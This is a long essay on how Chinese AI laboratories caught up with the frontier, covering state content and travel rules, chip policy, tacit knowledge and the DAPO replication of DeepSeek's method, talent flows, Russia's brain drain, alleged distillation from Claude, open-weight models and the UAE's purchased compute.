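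Police spending may still have had an indirect benefit. It helped SenseTime to grow, and SenseTime trained people who later moved into other work. Yan Junjie, for example, was a vice-president there before he founded MiniMax, one of China's leading language-model companies. But a large private market for computer vision could have supported that training just as well.

### Content rules

Every new AI service for the Chinese public must go through the registration system that Qian studied, and approval usually takes two to five months. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that officials still care mainly about information security and political content, and much less about catastrophic misuse or loss of control over AI.

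The five-month wait for registration mainly affects a company's first model. Qian explains that the register lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as a single entry, and few developers register their updates. If officials began to review every new version, the delay could add several months to China's lag.

The content rules also affect products more than research. A company can train a model, test it and publish a paper about it before the public uses it. The rules do take up staff time and money, which matters more to a start-up than to Alibaba.

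Officials also worry about where Chinese data goes. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by InternetUA. Companies' use of foreign models conflicts here with the government's wish to control information.

### Limits on travel

The limits on foreign travel could do more harm to research. China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and heads of state companies, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Extending similar limits to staff at private AI companies is a significant change, because these companies had been freer than state institutions. People on the list can still apply for permission to travel, but officials plan to add more names.

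The government became more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing made Meta undo the deal and took steps to limit American investment in sensitive technology. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by InternetUA, suggests that ambitious researchers may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. The policy could therefore drive away some of the people it is meant to keep.

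The national exit rules that took effect in September are also vague. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes the state-run China Daily as saying that they cover suspected breaches of trade rules "in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security". An engineer can't easily know whether a conversation with a foreign colleague would count. Azhar thought this kind of uncertainty would make researchers more cautious, and it now applies to technical subjects as well as political ones.

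There is no good evidence yet of how much the limits have hurt Chinese AI. They have existed for less than a year, and researchers can still read foreign papers and talk to people online. The damage is likely to be greatest for tacit knowledge.

### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

The American and Chinese governments both restrict Chinese developers' access to chips. The United States limits what Nvidia can sell them, and Beijing wants them to buy from Chinese companies. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, the technology analyst Dan Wang estimates that America has about seven times as much computing capacity as China and that its laboratories lead by six to nine months. He thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

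Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. ChinaTalk reports that, in leaked DeepSeek minutes, Liang said larger rivals needed them more, because DeepSeek could get "some noncompliant chips", and that he was buying from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese chip industry. If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek was spending some of its money on a national goal instead of on the best equipment for its own research.

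The policy could bring benefits later. Developers who use Chinese chips find faults in them and write software for them, and Soviet chipmakers suffered badly from having too few customers. Gul gives the encouraging example of LongCat 2.0, a model that the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A cheap model can attract many users without being highly capable, but LongCat shows that Chinese chips are good enough to train a competitive product.

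In the short term, less efficient chips leave less compute for experiments, and freedom to try new ideas is much less useful to researchers who lack the compute to test them. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American laboratories put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research. Serving existing customers took up most of his own team's compute, according to ChinaTalk.

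### The memory of Jack Ma

After the government stopped Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020, Jack Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that the heads of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi can never forget that the state could do the same to them. He thinks this is partly why China has no company worth more than a trillion dollars, while America has a dozen.

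People still started AI companies despite the fear. MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek all began after the crackdown, and Alibaba went on to build some of the most widely used open-weight models in the world. The crackdown may have discouraged other founders who would have done well, but there is no way to know how many.

It may also have affected how founders behave. Liang rarely speaks in public, and according to ChinaTalk he avoids glorifying individual researchers and insists that DeepSeek consists of "regular people". He has always been private, so fear of the state is only one possible explanation. A low profile probably does little harm to research. Research would suffer more if founders avoided projects that might make them too powerful, or told officials only what they wanted to hear.

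Beraja and colleagues suggest that the government needs AI companies' technology to stay in power, which might make the companies' property safer than Ma's was. But the same need gives the government more reason to control the companies, as the travel limits show.

### Direction, tolerance or success despite the state

State direction explains the least about China's best language models. The government set ambitious goals in 2017, but its laboratories did not build the leading models, and its investment funds spread their money over thousands of firms. The government helped more by providing resources that many companies could use. Public universities trained most of the researchers, and state laboratories gave some of them early experience with large models. China has also added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity-generating capacity since 2020, about ten times as much as the United States,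 according to Freedom Frequency. Osaji describes a national network that lets companies use spare computing capacity in other organisations' data centres.

Government tolerance explains DeepSeek much better. The government let a rich financier hire researchers, choose his own direction and publish the results. It also let dozens of companies compete, so some could fail without much damage to the country. Tech Buzz China reports that, by one count, two of 12 leading Chinese laboratories have dropped out of the race for the frontier.

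It is also partly true that China succeeded despite its government. Censorship, the threat of punishment and pressure to buy weaker chips all make developers' work harder. Tang Jie, who has benefited from state support more than most, said in January 2026 that the government should improve the business environment and treat small and large companies more equally, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

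DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a year before the reported travel limits on private AI staff began. R1's success therefore shows what Chinese researchers could do under political censorship when they had considerable freedom inside the laboratory and fewer limits on foreign contact. If Chinese laboratories keep up for several more years while the travel limits stay in force, the case that frontier research needs foreign contact will be much weaker.

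## Learning from abroad through publications and people

Despite China's limits on foreign travel, its researchers can still read whatever foreign laboratories publish. How much the limits hurt them depends on how much of a new method they have to learn from someone who has already made it work, rather than from a paper.

### What a paper leaves out

Michael Polanyi, who compared science to a shared jigsaw, also developed the idea of tacit knowledge, which he summed up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later tested the idea by studying how a new kind of laser spread between laboratories.

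A Canadian defence laboratory first ran the TEA laser, a powerful and fairly cheap gas laser, in 1968 and announced it in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned another that had a working laser, or taken on someone who knew how to build one.

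In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains one of the failures. People who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

Even the experts often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

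Laboratories withheld some information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British universities were free to talk to each other but hid things because they were competing. Still, a French laboratory and a British government laboratory built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians did, so a strong laboratory could evidently work out a good deal for itself.

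Scientists in an autocracy can also have know-how that others lack. Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Soviet measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Collins (2001) attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. For example, the Russians hung the crystal from a fine thread, which they sometimes greased by running it across the bridge of the nose.

### Why borrowers need research of their own

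The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Doing research therefore makes a firm better at learning from others, as well as producing new knowledge.

A firm can buy only some of this ability. New recruits may know the field well, but they still have to learn how their employer works and what it needs, and they need colleagues who can understand them.

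Cohen and Levinthal also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer notice which new developments are important, and so sees no reason to start again. If it does notice, catching up costs more than it would have earlier. The risk of lockout is a good reason for a country that relies on imports to keep funding research that looks like duplication. East German industries that cut their own research because they could steal West Germany's took this risk.

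### Rebuilding DeepSeek's method

DeepSeek's report on R1 shows how much a fairly open AI paper can leave out. It describes how the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. It also covers some failed experiments. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students.

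About two months later, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described an attempt by ByteDance and Tsinghua University to do the same. The researchers started from the same open-weight model and followed the published method, but scored only 30%.

In this method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. An answer might score 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training compares it with the rest of the group:

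advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and becomes more likely, and each wrong one gets about −0.6 and becomes less likely. But if all 16 are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens more often as the model improves, so more computation is wasted. Yu and colleagues replaced such problems with ones the model solved only some of the time.

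They also changed a cap on how far one update could raise the probability of a word. With a cap of 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% is hardly restricted. This kept unusual ideas rare, and the model's answers became too alike. Raising the cap to 28% helped. With these and a few other changes, the score rose to 50%.

| Change, added in order | Problem it dealt with | Score |
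|---|---|---|
| Published method alone | | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Training punished sound reasoning that was merely unfinished | 36% |
| Raise the cap on probability increases | Answers became too alike | 38% |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | A sudden cut-off gave a confusing signal | 41% |
| Give every word equal weight | Words in long answers counted for too little | 42% |
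| Replace problems the model always or never solves | The model learned nothing from them | 50% |

Not all the missing knowledge was tacit. *DAPO* (2025) complains that DeepSeek and OpenAI had concealed key details. The team also used its own training problems, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a strong team caught up in about two months and then released its code. A computer runs released code exactly as written, so code passes on much more know-how than a circuit diagram does.

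Training a large model from scratch involves many more decisions than this. Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, says most of the decisions that matter never reach the final paper. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, warns that research reports show only what worked. The company had trained a small language model on about a trillion tokens when its engineers noticed that it was doing worse than an older model half its size. They had split the model across several chips and mistakenly given each chip the same random starting numbers. They fixed the error and started again. An engineer who has been through such a failure knows what to check, and can save a new employer weeks of computing.

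### Who built DeepSeek's models

If people carry so much of this knowledge, it matters where Chinese AI researchers learned it. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people listed on DeepSeek's first five papers, using the institutions named on their publications. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors.

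Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and they were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

People who think China no longer needs foreign training can cite the 145, while those who think it still borrows can cite the 80 and the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers, only ten of whom have had wholly Chinese careers. Both groups are right about the numbers, but people who train in China can still learn from abroad. DeepSeek's engineers read foreign papers and use foreign code, and many Chinese students have teachers who trained abroad. Andrew Yao, for example, a Turing Award winner, left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004 and set up a famous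 computer science class there.

The author lists also include people who did no research. The V3 report lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering. Most of the others labelled data or handled business and compliance, and foreign research experience would have made little difference to their work.

The figures on American experience are less reliable than they look, because the publication catalogue behind the 2025 study has probably merged some people with the same name. The study's list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a fuel-cell company, which are unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek's engineers. It lists Liang Wenfeng as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and made his career in China. One of the most influential authors it names, Minghua Zhang, shares a name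 and a university with a well-known American climate scientist.

A profile that merges two or more people adds up their citations and is more likely to include time in America. This would exaggerate both the number of authors with American experience and how distinguished they are. In the 2025 study, authors with American affiliations averaged about 2,200 citations, but their median was 565. The catalogue also undercounts foreign experience, because it misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing. The finding that DeepSeek has many home-trained staff is fairly safe, but the finding that its best researchers trained in America needs to be checked against their CVs.

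### Microsoft in Beijing and the returnees

Chinese researchers could also learn from a foreign company without leaving China. Kai-Fu Lee, who had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Apple, was the first head of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia. The laboratory hired experienced researchers from abroad and trained large numbers of Chinese interns and doctoral students alongside them.

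Wang Jian left the laboratory for Alibaba, where he founded its cloud computing business. Yin Qi, a co-founder of Megvii, had been an intern there. Ya-Qin Zhang and Wei-Ying Ma, who helped supervise the work on *DAPO*, had held senior posts at the laboratory, as had Jiang Daxin, who founded the language-model company StepFun. Microsoft picked very able people, so many of them would probably have done well anyway, but few Chinese employers at the time could have taught them how a leading industrial laboratory works.

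The Chinese government also pays scientists to come home. It launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 and soon added a version for younger researchers. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that the younger programme attracted very good scientists but generally not the very best. After returning, they published more than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly as heads of research teams, probably because China gave them more funding and larger teams. The programme therefore imported skills acquired abroad and used domestic resources to make them more productive.

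Companies can now attract people without such programmes. Yang Zhilin completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, after internships at Google and Meta, and returned to China to start a company, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). While in America, he helped develop XLNet, an important early language model, with researchers at Google, which gave him first-hand experience of large language models years before he founded Moonshot.

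Carnegie China, a think tank, found that 46.4% of top AI researchers worked in America in 2022 and 27.1% in China. By 2025 China was ahead, with 40.6% to America's 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities topped the study's ranking of workplaces. If the study relied on conference papers, as earlier rankings by its co-author Damien Ma did, it would have missed many people at American laboratories that now publish little.

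The return of many star researchers does not seem to be the main cause. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working in America in 2019 and found that 87 were still there. The two studies are consistent if most researchers who left China years ago have stayed abroad, while more of the younger ones never leave.

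China has had much less success recruiting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Most of the researchers China brings in from abroad are still its own citizens, so its recruitment depends on Chinese students being able to go abroad.

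### The China Initiative

American policy has tested what Chinese researchers lose when they work less with Americans. In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led it to prosecute several academics over undisclosed links to China. By the time the department ended the campaign in February 2022, joint projects had become harder to fund and riskier for the Americans involved.

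In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues compared researchers in China who had worked with American co-authors before the Initiative with other researchers there, both before and after it began. The average quality of the first group's papers fell relative to the second's, and so did the quality of their co-authors. The first group also worked less with Americans and turned towards more basic research.

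The most productive researchers lost more, as did those working on subjects that Americans dominated. Similarly, after 1914, scientists suffered most in fields that had relied on enemy research. This pattern supports Huang's view that China borrowed part of its openness through collaboration.

But citations measure quality imperfectly. A well-known American co-author brings attention to a paper as well as ideas, so some papers may have lost readers without becoming worse. Aghion and his colleagues also studied science in general. A biologist may need an American partner's samples or equipment, whereas an AI researcher can often download what a partner would have supplied.

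The Initiative was meant to stop knowledge from leaving the United States, but it may also have helped China by persuading some scientists to move there. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), the sociologist Yu Xie and his colleagues found that more scientists of Chinese descent were leaving the United States for China. In their survey of such scientists at American universities, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

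### Russia after 2022

In Russia, by contrast, researchers have left and foreign partners have broken off contact. The country had been a respectable follower in AI. In June 2022 Yandex, its largest internet company, released a language model with 100 billion parameters, two years after OpenAI released the larger GPT-3.

By then, many of the people who could build such models were leaving because of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that December that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly 10% of the total, had left during the year and not returned. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (2023), the data scientist Johannes Wachs checked the locations that very active Russian programmers listed on GitHub, a website for sharing code. By November 2022, 11.1% of them listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of programmers from similar nearby countries. Those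 who left had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in 2024, kept several technology businesses and more than 1,000 staff abroad, and renamed itself Nebius. In September 2025, Nebius agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing worth more than $17 billion.

Russia also lost much of its foreign collaboration. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, the day after the invasion, and Germany's main research organisations froze joint projects. But AI papers and code stayed online, so Russian developers could still follow the published work.

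Russian companies have used published foreign work to keep developing large models, though they remain behind the leaders. In November 2025 the state-controlled bank Sber released a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has about 700 billion parameters and uses DeepSeek's published design. Earlier that year, Yandex had built YandexGPT 5 Pro on Alibaba's Qwen. A senior Sber executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters that Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China. He was promoting his own industry, however, and no Russian model was near the top of the main international rankings at the time.

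Western governments also cut off sales of advanced chips in 2022, so the departures only partly explain Russia's lag. Russia was short of chips even before that. Yandex's largest supercomputer, Chervonenkis, had about 1,600 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, while High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had 10,000. Russian companies also had far less money to invest. Russia would probably still be well behind even if its companies had kept their prewar staff.

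The Russian case suggests that a country that loses people can still follow public designs, as long as it keeps some good engineers. The loss probably matters more for original work, since the best-connected programmers were the most likely to leave. Soviet mathematics also lost many of its best people after 1989, but the field they left was much stronger than Russian AI was in 2022.

### When papers and people are enough

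Papers can be enough to catch up when the leaders publish their methods and the follower has capable engineers and plenty of compute for trial and error. ByteDance and Tsinghua had all three. A country without experienced engineers usually needs to bring in some people who have already done the work, as China did through Microsoft and the returnees.

Researchers abroad learn less from papers when leading laboratories keep their newest methods secret, as American ones increasingly do. The people who have used those methods then become the main source, just as the American and Chinese governments are making it harder for them to move between countries. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, expects senior figures to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. He says that "what stops moving is the tacit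 layer", meaning the know-how that isn't written down.

A good domestic training system can replace foreign universities, and China seems to have built one for AI. But it can't replace foreign discoveries, because teachers can only pass on what they know, and the field keeps advancing. An isolated country would lose much less if it produced half of the best new work than if it produced a tenth. Other countries would lose something too, because they could no longer learn from it.

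China can therefore probably follow the frontier closely without sending students abroad. But DeepSeek's home-trained engineers have always been able to read foreign research, so there is no comparable evidence that China could do so without it.

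## Acquiring AI through model outputs, open weights, purchase and theft

Researchers can also learn from a foreign model without reading a paper about it or meeting anyone who built it. They can train their own model on its answers, or download it if its developer has released the weights. Rich governments can buy chips and hire foreign experts, and thieves can steal what isn't for sale. Suppliers can close some of these channels much more easily than others, which matters to a country that depends on them.

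### What a student model receives

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". Google researchers named the method in 2015. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "cat" 70%, "dog" 20% and "piano" almost nothing, a student trained to match those figures learns that "dog" would also have been reasonable, which it could not learn from the word "cat" alone.

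As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, outsiders can't do this with a closed model because its owner doesn't give customers the probabilities they would need. Instead, they collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to reproduce them.

Training a model on another model's answers saves effort because somebody else has paid to train the teacher, and the owner's chips produce the answers. Lambert calls it a shortcut to more compute, and it is especially attractive to developers who are short of chips. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers and to train a small Llama model on them.

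But a model trained on another model's outputs may learn its style and not its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and his colleagues at Berkeley trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the training examples didn't cover, the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

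Student models learn more from a teacher model's step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on the AIME mathematics competition after reinforcement learning. The same starting model scored 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. OpenAI has since found that students given a teacher's exact reasoning did better than students given summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). American developers now try to hide this reasoning from customers.

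DeepSeek concluded from its own results that distillation was effective and economical, but that moving past the current frontier might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning. In distillation, the teacher model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. Its answers also leave out the failed experiments behind it and the design that makes it fast to run, so DeepSeek could not have obtained its new attention method by questioning Claude.

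A student model can still overtake its teacher if its developers add something of their own. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. He also warns that training on a teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse. Finding out why is a research problem, so distillation also requires absorptive capacity.

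### What Anthropic alleges

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on Claude's answers without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) put the total at more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Seven months later, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns, some much larger, by seven laboratories.

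| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
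| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The February allegations also differed in what each company sought from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot wanted those abilities too, along with data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek collected reasoning and had Claude grade answers. It also asked Claude for censorship-safe replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was importing help with censorship from a freer country, much as Eddie Yang's experiment suggested an autocracy could.

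Anthropic competes with all these companies, and it traced the campaigns mainly through its own records, which outsiders can't inspect. China's Ministry of Commerce called similar American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

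Other sources support the basic allegation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek early in the year, and Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that it accused Moonshot in September. The same month, three American security agencies named six Chinese firms. The most independent evidence comes from Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. It is therefore fairly clear that distillation is widespread, but much less clear how far behind China would be without it.

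### Whether China depends on distillation

Anthropic says that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Jamestown Foundation, 2026) calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models, but concludes that its role is "not decisive". The White House memorandum of April 2026 is often cited in support of Anthropic's view. The passages quoted in Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describe "deliberate, industrial-scale" copying, but do not address whether China could manage without it.

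Some of Cheung's evidence comes from Chinese researchers' tests of whether Chinese models would reveal a foreign origin. Output from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified the model as Claude, and output from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because chatbot answers are common on the web and any developer might collect them by accident. DeepSeek has acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and said it had not added them deliberately.

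Lambert thinks people exaggerate the importance of distillation. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he estimated roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at a similar stage of training.

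The September figures weaken the part of his argument that rests on quantity. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges come to between 120 and 300 billion tokens in two weeks, and Alibaba's 151 million to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion in three months. These amounts are no longer negligible, although not all of this became training data. Some of DeepSeek's traffic, for example, consisted of requests from its own customers that it had passed to Claude.

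His argument about reinforcement learning holds up better. In that stage of training, another model's answers can't replace the student's own attempts. Producing those attempts takes most of the compute, which the student's developer has to supply. Chinese laboratories' published work shows that they are very good at this kind of training. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version of R1 without first showing it another model's worked solutions, and its AIME score rose from about 16% to 71%. The test wasn't perfectly clean because V3's web data included OpenAI answers, but most of the improvement came from practice.

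A teacher model is most useful for providing the first examples a student model needs before it can practise productively. A company could instead pay human experts to write those examples, as American laboratories do on a large scale. The newsletter Interconnected reports that China has no comparable industry, but argues that it could build one fairly easily and predicts only a temporary setback if distillation stops. It also expected technology giants to need distillation much less than independent laboratories, because the giants have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later allegations against Alibaba don't fit that expectation well, although a company may use distillation because it is convenient, even if it doesn't need to.

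ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rival models in 2023, and Anthropic has not accused the company of distillation. Several smaller Chinese laboratories that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). This suggests that distillation speeds up progress. But ByteDance still builds very good models, so a Chinese company can apparently follow the frontier without distilling on anything like Alibaba's scale. This is only one company, and it may have fallen behind for other reasons.

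Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which recommends sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves a model. A developer could measure it by training two copies of the same model with equal compute, using a rival's answers to train only one of them. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. This is evidence that distillation helps, but not that it is essential.

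The best test would be to see what happens when access ends, and such a test may have begun. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. If the cut applied evenly, a 90 percent reduction would leave Alibaba with about 15 million exchanges every three months, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three laboratories in February. A 99 percent reduction would leave it with 1.5 million.

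Even a complete cut-off would take time to show its effects, because laboratories can keep using data they have already collected and can turn to other models. Researchers could compare the companies Anthropic accused with ByteDance over the next few generations of models. If the accused companies lose ground to ByteDance while everyone's chip supply stays much the same, distillation was important. If their lag behind the American frontier hardly changes, Lambert was right. For now, the evidence suggests that distillation shortens China's lag, but that Chinese developers would remain close followers without it.

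### Open weights as a legal channel

Developers willingly release open-weight models, which give other labs more access than a model's answers alone would. A lab that downloads one can see its full output probabilities, modify it and run it offline. The developer can refuse to release its next model, but it can't take back files people have already downloaded.

Meta did the most to make AI available through open weights. It gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights about a week later. That July it released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Chinese researchers adapted it for many purposes, including some that Meta had forbidden. In 2024, for example, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a Llama model to build an intelligence-gathering tool. Meta said the use was unauthorised.

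Leading Chinese companies more often borrowed Llama's design and trained their own weights. DeepSeek wrote in its first report on a large language model, in January 2024, that the model's detailed design "largely follows" Llama's. In 2023, an outside developer noticed that Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI had renamed two components in its Yi model, and the company then acknowledged that Yi used Llama's structure. 01.AI had trained Yi from scratch on its own data. Borrowing a proven design saved these companies from using scarce compute on designs that might fail, but they still had to train the models themselves, which was the expensive part.

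By 2026 the flow had partly reversed. Fudan University counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 27,000 from Llama. In March the American coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without disclosing that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Outside developers found the Kimi name in the software, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that Kimi was the base. His colleague Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into that base. Cursor therefore added substantially to what it borrowed, using about three times as much compute for its own training by Robinson's estimate.

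Bigger companies use open models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Meta was using Qwen and two American open models to help train a new model.

China now supplies much of the AI available as open weights. If American companies stopped releasing weights, Chinese developers would lose relatively little, and Russian companies that build on Qwen and DeepSeek would hardly be affected. Supplying these models doesn't put China ahead at the frontier, however. Developers build on Qwen and Kimi partly because they can't download the best American models, and a count of derivatives measures popularity more than ability.

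### The United Arab Emirates and import by purchase

The United Arab Emirates has far fewer researchers than China and has relied more on money. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released the first Falcon models in 2023, and they briefly led a popular ranking of open models. The institute trained the largest, which had 180 billion parameters, on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips at a time, rented through Amazon's cloud service. Researchers from LightOn, a French company, helped prepare the training data. The UAE funded and directed Falcon, but much of the expertise and nearly all the equipment were foreign.

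The United Arab Emirates has also recruited for the longer term. Eric Xing, a Chinese-born computer scientist, left Carnegie Mellon to become president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The university has hired most of its professors from abroad. In 2025 it opened an institute for large models with offices in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, so it can employ people who don't want to move to the Gulf.

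Buying a supercomputer may give the buyer little control over it. G42 bought supercomputers from Cerebras, and the first stood in Santa Clara, California, where Cerebras ran it under American law. G42 and the university used it to train Jais, an Arabic and English model, but the American government could have stopped them at any time.

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 had already been removing Chinese equipment. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had told the Financial Times in December 2023 that it couldn't work with both the American and Chinese sides. Advanced chips were also harder to get than Zhang suggested in The Strategist, because since 2023 American companies had needed licences to send the best ones to the Emirates.

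The US government has since approved some very large chip sales, with conditions. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the campus's best-known part, Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft also received licences for chips in its Emirati data centres. The Emirates supply the land, the electricity and much of the money, but American companies run much of the computing, and American officials decide whether the country gets more chips.

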